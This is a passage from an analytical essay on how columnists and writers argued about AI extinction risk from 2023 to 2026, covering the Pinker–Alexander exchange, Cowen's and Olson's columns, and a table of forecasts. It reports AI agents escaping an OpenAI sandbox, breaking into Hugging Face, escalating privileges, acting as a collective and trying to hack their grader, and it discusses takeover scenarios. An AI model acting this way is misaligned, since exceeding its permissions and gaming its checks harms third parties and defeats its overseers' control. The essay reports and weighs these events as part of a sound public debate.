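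Writers outside the newspapers used similar substitutes. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Cory Doctorow, who posts as mostlysignssomeportents (2026), addressed the doomers directly and admitted at the start that he doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so. That is a clear position on premise 1, but he then called worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, M. F. Robbins (2026) recalled that in 1009 King Æthelred ordered three days of prayer and fasting to keep a Viking army away, and that five years later the Archbishop of York preached that the world was nearing its end. This is an odd story to choose for reassurance, because although the world didn't end, the Vikings were real and burned Oxford.

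Others did better. Neil Chilson's review in *Reason* passes the test because he named Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, started from their own definition of intelligence and disputed premises 2 and 3. The first two parts of the test are easier for a book reviewer, who has to say what is in the book. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* opens with Andrea Miotti, who had called in the same magazine for a treaty to ban superintelligence, and summarises his case before disputing premise 1. The summary is slightly inaccurate because it describes AI systems escaping control and reprogramming themselves to adopt new goals, whereas on the usual account developers create the unwanted goals by accident during training.

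### Contact between named columnists

None of the fourteen columns is mainly a reply to Ezra Klein, Ross Douthat, Kevin Roose or Peggy Noonan, columnists who have written about the dangers or strangeness of AI.

The two sides came closest to a direct exchange on a newspaper's opinion page in April 2023, when Niall Ferguson and Cowen were both writing for Bloomberg Opinion. In a column that BusinessWorld carried, Ferguson introduced "my Bloomberg Opinion colleague Tyler Cowen" as a more pragmatic critic of Yudkowsky, and quoted Cowen's question about what a six-month pause in social media would have taught anyone. Ferguson's immediate response to Cowen and the other critics was that AI's defenders "all seem to be quite heavily invested in AI", while he himself had "zero skin in this game". That doesn't answer Cowen, because how much people can learn in six months doesn't depend on who owns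 shares. Cowen's columns of May and June discussed Hinton and the extinction statement rather than Ferguson's column.

Klein, of the *New York Times*, interviewed Yudkowsky after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Newport named both men in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* and repeated Yudkowsky's comparison with ants, that people who build a skyscraper on top of an ant heap aren't trying to kill the ants. He disputed premise 1 most plainly in September 2026, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, whose first point is that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". But Newport writes a newsletter, not a newspaper column, and he disagreed more with Yudkowsky than with Klein.

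Columnists on the worried side read one another. Noonan's column calling for a long pause relied on Roose's account of a conversation with Microsoft's chatbot, which had told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose worried less about the chatbot's factual errors than about the chance that such systems would learn to persuade people to do harmful things, and might eventually do dangerous things themselves. The sceptics who later cited Noonan's column as an example of technopanic did so without showing that Roose was wrong.

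Cowen's dispute with Matthew Yglesias in 2026, over whether people who fear AI should bet on it, is the best example of two regular opinion writers answering each other, but it took place on a blog and in a newsletter. Most of the earlier replies to Cowen also appeared in newsletters. Readers of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter debated one of the sceptics' main points, that weapons already threaten to destroy humanity. One thought nuclear or biological annihilation was only a matter of time. Another replied that AI doesn't automatically reduce those threats, and that nuclear weapons probably couldn't kill everyone. The exchange bears directly on Cowen's claim that AI will lower the total risk to humanity, but people who read him only in a newspaper would not have seen it.

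### Worried writers who sidestepped the sceptics

Ferguson's remark about investments is the same kind of argument Parmy Olson made two months later against the other side. Noonan treated Microsoft no better than Kessler treated the digirati. She compared the chatbot to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, then reduced the company's response to Roose to a breezy thank-you for helping to find flaws in an early model. Microsoft had also limited the length of conversations, because long ones seemed to set off the strange behaviour. That fix may have been inadequate, but if Noonan wanted to show that the company was careless, she should have explained why.

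Thomas Friedman, arguing for cooperation with China, answered an imaginary reader who called him crazy. He could instead have answered Cowen or Lowry, who had both published the case for racing China and would have been harder opponents.

The worried side also questions its opponents' motives. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, wrote that industry insiders and political groups with "less-than-pure motivations" were promoting much of the criticism that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. He conceded that well-funded groups were also promoting the warnings. If he is right about the money, readers have reason to distrust some anonymous social media accounts, but not to dismiss Lowry's question about how an AI would obtain a physical weapon.

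### Pinker and Alexander, September to November 2026

The longest exchange of the period took place outside the regular columns. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He wrote that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that the result depends on who turns up to vote. He denied having insulted Alexander, said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person, and set out his objections in writing.

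Alexander (2026) responded on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He said he would answer Pinker's four arguments first and impugn Pinker's honour afterwards. Pinker published his rejoinder on 23 November. By then each had quoted the other at length, so the exchange passes the first two parts of the test more clearly than any column in the table.

Pinker first argued that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to AI and ends in omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

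Alexander replied that he needed no theory of intelligence, because GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point AI will pass humans. He accepted that progress will eventually level off, but said nobody has a compelling reason to think it will do so just below the human level. He also cited research on primates, birds and other animals which found that species that do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. He saw a similar pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

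This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing, but a weaker one to the claim that abilities are uneven. A general tendency allows for large gaps, so a model could be brilliant at mathematics and poor at running a laboratory. Pinker's point about experiments needs a separate answer. Even a very intelligent AI would have to wait for cells to grow, which could slow its progress in biology a great deal. But to be dangerous, it would need to know more than the people trying to stop it, not everything.

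Alexander's best evidence came from the argument's long history. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* describes emails in which Pinker, Gary Marcus and others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Alexander and Aaronson were more impressed by its abilities. One blunder was on a sum in which someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another. In 2022 Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander wrote that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

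Alexander clearly won this part, which concerns premise 1. But a record of wrong forecasts about ability doesn't show that Pinker is wrong about danger. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had shared Pinker's low opinion of GPT-3 and was still terrified of what such systems would become.

Pinker also disputed premises 2 and 3. He has long held that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. The introduction to Pinker in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his remark that stories of AI tyranny "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", even though megalomania is a product of natural selection in one species of primate. Hollis Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, summarised Alexander's position as the view that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. The two claims are compatible.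 An AI with no desire for power might still acquire money, computers or access because they help with almost any task, as OpenAI's agents did when they cheated in the summer of 2026. Pinker's remark is a good reply to stories like *The Terminator*, but it doesn't refute most of premise 2.

According to Hollis Robbins's satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Pinker also argued that we are protected because AI depends on chips and electricity that humans supply. Alexander expected people to hand that control over. Pinker opened his rejoinder with a passage from "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander helped to write. The passage already contains a reply to the point about dependence, because in it the AI spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before killing people. The dispute is therefore about whether governments and companies would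 let an AI build its own factories and power supply. Analysing intelligence can't settle that, but we can watch how much control companies give to AI over the next few years.

Pinker's last main target was Alexander's estimate that AI has between a one in five and a one in three chance of wiping out humanity. He dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points". He is right that nobody has derived them from a tested model, but he has no such model to support calling most doomer scenarios "preposterous". He reported fairly that "AI 2027" gave 2027 only as the single most likely year, with later median dates. If the events it describes don't happen in 2027, that would therefore count mainly against the scenario's timing.

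Hollis Robbins noticed that Pinker and Alexander agreed on more than their tone suggested. Both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it, and neither wants to ban it now. Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for harm, and Alexander wants limits on computing power. Their agreement on bans may not last, because Alexander thinks the world will need a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails. Readers of Pinker's social media posts in September would not have guessed that he wanted regulation, which became clear only after two months of argument.

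The exchange had its faults. Alexander admitted that he had proposed the debate to defend his side's honour, not to seek the truth. The two men also spent time on whether machines can suffer, an important question but one with little bearing on whether machines will kill us. Neither gave up his main conclusion. The host of *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast episode dated 27 November (Shermer, 2026), still asked in the introduction whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Quieter exchanges may change more minds. The newsletter writer Richard Hanania published an email discussion with Pinker, *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, and wrote that talking to Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson had shifted his views "quite a bit".

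### Innocent reasons for leaving the argument out

Pinker's rejoinder takes about 52 minutes to read. At 250 words a minute, that is 13,000 words, or about sixteen 800-word columns. No newspaper would give a columnist that much space, so it is unfair to expect the same depth from a column.

A short column can't cover all four premises, but it has room for one opponent and one premise, so the word limit doesn't explain everything. Pinker stated his first argument in 85 words, and Alexander gave the core of his reply in about 60. Together the two passages would fill less than a fifth of an 800-word column. Ferguson named Yudkowsky and four of his critics in a single piece and quoted most of them.

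Columnists also write quickly for people who may never have heard of misalignment. Newport followed his essay on the Anthropic warnings with a second piece, published a day after the warnings, because he feared some of his conclusions had been hard to follow. Explaining the opposing case takes up space, and readers may still not follow the dispute. Hollis Robbins complained that even after Pinker and Alexander had written so much, the public saw "a frightened man and a calm man" and had little idea what they were arguing about.

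A better excuse is that the case for worry comes in many forms, so whichever one a columnist answers, someone can reply that they hold a different one. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) sets out three claims that many AI safety researchers share: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world within years. Williams warned against dismissing as charlatans the people who believe this. None of these claims is that AI will have goals nobody intended, so a columnist could refute all three without addressing premise 2. The law blogger Kip Currier quotes an opinion piece whose writer compares himself to a European around 1500 hearing conflicting reports about the Indies. Some people tell him that AI will matter about as much as the internet, others compare it to the Industrial Revolution,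 and others expect utopia or apocalypse.

This excuse was even stronger in the spring of 2023. The extinction statement contained no argument, so Cowen and Olson had no premises to dispute when they wrote about it that June. They could have responded to Yudkowsky's essay in TIME, which had been in print for two months and offered many premises.

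## Who changed position as AI advanced, and who did not?

By the autumn of 2026 columnists had much more to respond to than the one-sentence statement of 2023. AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, three Anthropic researchers had said publicly that AI might kill everyone, and the head of Anthropic had called for slower progress. These events gave columnists who had called the danger absurd reason to reconsider, but those who mainly objected to pauses and licences could accept all of this and still object.

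### The attack on Hugging Face

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI said that one of its unreleased models had escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI had paused the model. A day later, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company disclosed a more serious incident in which models it was testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped and broken into Hugging Face.

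The models were working on ExploitGym, one of OpenAI's internal tests, and according to the company they became "hyperfocused" on obtaining the solution. They found a previously unknown flaw in software OpenAI was running and used it to reach the open internet. They then entered Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the platform processes data. There they gained higher privileges and moved between internal systems, taking tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

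Michael Hiltzik blamed OpenAI instead of the bots, pointing out that the company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The reduced safeguards help explain why the models did not refuse to hack, but not why they attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack, or why the sandbox failed to hold them. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective "far beyond what researchers intended". A sceptic can fairly reply that the objective still came from OpenAI, but believers in the doom argument had warned that an AI could do unforeseen harm while pursuing a goal people gave it.

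### The warnings of September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views within about two days, and its AI reporter complained that the post left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, both senior Anthropic researchers, agreed with Coxon. Marks said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

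Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the argument was not new. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings impossible to validate, but added that its reporters had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly frightened. Those conversations are evidence of what insiders believe, but only indirect evidence of whether they are right.

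Coxon's finances are relevant to the charge that such warnings are a sales pitch. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company, although Hubinger and Marks still worked there.

Dario Amodei published his essay on 12 September, the same day as CP24's *Anthropic CEO calls for ‘pacing the frontier’ of AI race* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that the agents had acted as a devoted collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them.

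He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be an economic disaster, but extinction would require further steps.

Amodei changed his recommendation more than his view of the danger. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and he compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought there was plenty to study. If he is right, Tyler Cowen's objection that a delay "would accomplish very little" was a good one when Cowen made it but has since become weaker.

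### Olson's two columns

Parmy Olson changed her position more clearly than any other regular columnist who had dismissed the extinction warnings. In June 2023 she called the supposed threat ludicrous and the talk about it a marketing ploy. On 14 September 2026, in a Bloomberg column that Newsday carried, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026), she complained that Amodei had not gone far enough. She wrote that the dangers of trying to design superintelligent models "may simply be too great". That claim is much weaker than Coxon's, but it contradicts her earlier view that the threat was ludicrous.

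She also changed her mind about how to prevent a catastrophe. In 2023 she thought that examining AI systems closely would help. When Amodei offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, she replied that this "simply kicks the can down the road". She now wanted him to halt his firm's most advanced research, particularly any work on agents that can create their own successors.

Her distrust of the companies did not change. She mentioned Amodei's "tendency to exaggerate" and called his plan vague. She also wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had, for competitive reasons, obscured how their models process information, which made the models harder to monitor. In 2023 she had criticised the companies for building systems that outsiders could not inspect.

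In both columns Olson asked how people who believed the warnings could keep building AI. In 2023 she used the question to cast doubt on the executives' sincerity, and in 2026 to argue that Amodei should stop. The question works better in the second column, because anyone who believes that a line of research could kill everyone has a very good reason to end it. Amodei answers that if careful companies don't build AI, authoritarian governments may control it. Olson treats this as the familiar Silicon Valley belief that superintelligence is inevitable and the "good guys" must get there first.

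Olson seems to have changed her mind because of what AI systems had done. Researchers who work on recursive self-improvement say they can do it safely in a sandbox, but Olson pointed out that OpenAI's agents had already escaped from one. She also wrote that AI agents become more likely to deceive people as they become more powerful. One summer's incidents can't establish that trend, but they are enough to show that a sandbox is a poor guarantee of safety.

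She cited biologists' voluntary 1974 moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments to show that scientists can stop. It is a good precedent for halting a narrow kind of work, though the biologists had much less money at stake than the labs do. Her other precedent was the United Arab Emirates' agreement not to enrich uranium. The Emirates got access to American nuclear technology in return, and nobody has offered Anthropic a comparable deal.

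Olson argued that Anthropic could still be very valuable if it concentrated on helping customers use its existing models. Many businesses prefer small, cheap models for specific tasks, she wrote, and have trouble fitting even those into their work. She noted that OpenAI had cut the price of its smaller Luna model by 80 per cent in July as corporate customers watched their spending. Investors might object, because after such a cut a company has to sell five times as much to earn the same revenue.

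Her account of the market is hard to reconcile with her 2023 column. If businesses mostly want modest tools, telling them that AI might wipe out humanity seems unlikely to attract them as customers.

### Cowen and the death of the AI safety movement

Cowen never thought AI would stay weak, so he had less to reconsider, but he did misjudge the debate. He opened his May 2024 Bloomberg column, which The Irish Times carried, by saying the month would be remembered as the one in which "the AI safety movement died".

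Besides the stock market and the shortage of scientific models predicting doom, Cowen cited evidence from politics, industry and philosophy. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had issued a plan with a lot of federal support for AI research, and Cowen thought lawmakers preferred the risks of American AI to those of Chinese AI with no American rival. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released better products that spring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had done much to spread the fear of extinction from AI, had published a more optimistic book, and his institute at Oxford had closed.

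The political evidence was the strongest. The institute's closure was weak evidence, because its staff blamed administrative trouble with the university, not a loss of faith in their ideas. Better products showed that companies were competing, and people worried about safety had been complaining about that competition for years.

Capelouto (2024) reported in *The AI safety movement is waning* that far fewer people attended that month's AI summit in Seoul than the British one six months earlier, and that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for making extremely powerful AI safe. But 16 companies made new safety commitments in Seoul, and on the same day European ministers approved the AI Act.

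Zvi Mowshowitz thought Cowen had made his claim at almost the worst possible time. In *AI #65*, that month's issue of his newsletter, he postponed a full answer because he had too much else to cover, including the departures from OpenAI and the California Senate's vote for SB 1047. He added that Cowen had not withdrawn any part of the claim. A LessWrong reader offered a narrower version of it in *A fight between ‘Big Tech’ and ‘Silicon Valley’*, suggesting that the hope of achieving safety through the companies' self-restraint had died.

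The narrower claim has held up better than Cowen's claim that the movement died in May 2024. Within four months California's legislature had passed SB 1047, and by the end of 2025 both California and New York had laws on frontier models. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slowdown. People don't remember May 2024 as the month the movement died, though Cowen could say that it did and then revived as AI improved. Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators but wanted governments to require the same of its competitors, so even he was not relying on self-restraint alone.

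In that column, Cowen also recommended building AI systems, releasing them and fixing the problems along the way. He argued that when people invented the printing press, "very few safety issues were worked out beforehand". The attack on Hugging Face can support either side of this argument. OpenAI found a serious problem while the damage was still small, which is how trial and error should work. But the worst behaviour involved a model that the company had not released, so learning from customers' use would have come too late to prevent it.

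### Cowen and the economists' statement

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement that a group of economists published on 13 July 2026, a week before OpenAI's disclosures. The statement says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that the resulting economic change could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, with risks that include "large-scale job displacement". It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. More than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it at publication, and nearly 2,000 had signed two days later. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) named Cowen and Niall Ferguson among the signatories.

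The prediction in the statement fits what Cowen had written since March 2023, when he called AI a radical new technology whose effects nobody could foresee. The statement does not mention extinction, so he conceded nothing to the doomers. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* that in May 2026 Cowen expected the difficulty to be adjustment, not mass unemployment. The statement's reference to lost jobs is compatible with that view, since workers displaced by AI may find other jobs.

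Cowen's signature is harder to reconcile with his advice to fix problems as they arise. Anton Korinek, an organiser who was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Cowen may have taken "guardrails" to mean light measures. Axios noted that the organisers had won broad agreement by keeping the text vague.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, rejected the statement for reasons similar to Cowen's earlier ones. On a Cato Institute podcast, he said that aeroplanes were dangerous at first, yet no regulator told Orville Wright how to set the flaps. He wanted anyone who proposes a regulation to identify a market failure and show how the rule would correct it. He also warned that established interests can use vague fears as cover when they want the government to protect them from competition.

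Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, was also critical. He headed his post on the statement with the politician's fallacy: "We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this."

In August Cowen returned to the subject in The Free Press. A friend had asked what could stop AI or slow it significantly, and he answered, "Not much." He accepted that AI might be a bubble and that one or more of the big companies might go bankrupt, but noted that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash and that builders kept building homes after the housing crash.

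These examples show that a technology can outlive a financial crash, but not that it can withstand governments determined to slow it. Cochrane gave a counterexample in the Cato interview, where he said that vague fears had shut off nuclear power for a generation. Cowen's answer is also in some tension with his 2024 column, which called the hundreds of state AI bills the biggest obstacle to AI development. If little can slow AI significantly, those bills were a smaller threat than he suggested. He has consistently thought that AI will be powerful and that trying to halt it is a mistake, but he has been less consistent about how easily politicians could halt it.

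### Columnists who held firm

Several regular columnists still rejected the warnings that autumn, for different reasons. Hiltzik blamed human carelessness for the Hugging Face attack, Cal Thomas recalled failed prophecies, and Mark O'Connell saw another round of hype. S. Prasannarajan, writing in the Indian magazine *Open*, headlined his response to Amodei's essay *Alarmist Intelligence* (2026). Michael Lind's comparison with Covid appeared in the same weeks, though it was not a regular newspaper column.

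The summer's events could most easily have overturned Hiltzik's reason, and he at least discussed them. No incident could have changed Thomas's list of failed prophecies, which would be just as long if AI were about to kill everyone. O'Connell's complaint about hype could likewise be true whatever the agents had done. Their autumn columns also show only what they thought at the time, so without an earlier column on the same question, a reader can't tell whether they already held that view or had just adopted it.

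Other critics attacked the companies without dismissing the danger. D'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, an article for The New World, mocked Anthropic's "pious claims" about averting an apocalypse, but according to the article's summary, the company's share sale and the pace of the technology were bringing one closer. Olson's second column has much the same combination. Kampmark (2026), in *Counterfeit righteousness*, published on the Australian site On Line Opinion, asked why the people who warn about superintelligence had developed it. That is a reasonable question to put to Amodei, but his answer would not change how dangerous the technology is.

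Cal Newport, the newsletter writer, took a middle position. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalled an alarm from 2023, when a former OpenAI engineer was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. He was more shocked that Coxon's colleagues agreed than he was by the resignation. In his follow-up, Newport insisted that "We have no idea how to create such machines", but he accepted in its title that chasing superintelligence could still cause harm. Someone who holds that view can take the Hugging Face attack seriously without accepting premise 1, that companies are likely to build AI more capable than people.

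Richard Hanania, also a newsletter writer, moved in the other direction, becoming less worried after talking to Steven Pinker and Robin Hanson. Daron Acemoglu had already favoured caution when he signed the pause letter in 2023, but he forecast only modest economic gains from AI, and in 2024 Cowen cited that forecast as a sign that experts were not expecting doom. In July 2026 Acemoglu signed the economists' statement and said that steering AI must be "a first priority". He was now willing to say that AI might transform the economy within a decade, so Cowen can no longer cite him as he did in 2024.

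### How the forecasts turned out

Sceptical columnists have made few checkable forecasts, and most of those concern politics. For comparison, the table includes an editorial and two forecasts by people at Anthropic. One is by Jason Clinton, the company's chief information security officer, whom Mowshowitz quoted in May 2024. Clinton saw about an 85 per cent chance that within 6 to 18 months language models would be able to work through most open-source code and find security flaws.

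| Forecast | Made by and when | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a brief pause will grow into wider opposition to AI progress | Bloomberg's editorial board, 2023 | Largely right, though the pause letter may not be the cause |
| People will remember May 2024 as the month the AI safety movement died | Cowen, May 2024 | Wrong |
| Washington is keener to speed AI up than to hinder it | Cowen, May 2024 | Mostly right, though in June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's strongest models |
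| A rush of state bills typically leads to a coordinated federal law | Cowen, May 2024, with doubts about the result | Not yet, as Congress has passed no such law |
| AI will be able to find flaws in most open-source code within 18 months | Clinton, May 2024 | Broadly right |
| The kind of AI that people fear is a long way off | Young, May 2026 | Undecided, but AI has advanced quickly since |
| Little could stop AI or slow it significantly | Cowen, August 2026 | Right so far, as the labs have discussed limits without agreeing on any |
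| A swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months | Amodei, September 2026 | Undecided until September 2027 |

Clinton's forecast was about what AI would be able to do, and in August 2025 AI systems in a US government contest found flaws in open-source programs on their own. Another of his forecasts was a little early. He gave even odds that Anthropic would need the next level of safeguards in its safety policy within nine months, and it took about a year.

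Toby Young gave no date for "a long way off", so he can keep saying it indefinitely. Amodei gave a period, but he wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet, so a year without a takeover would not prove him wrong. Researchers could test his claim more directly by measuring how well agents in 2027 break into computers and keep control of them inside a secure copy of a large network.
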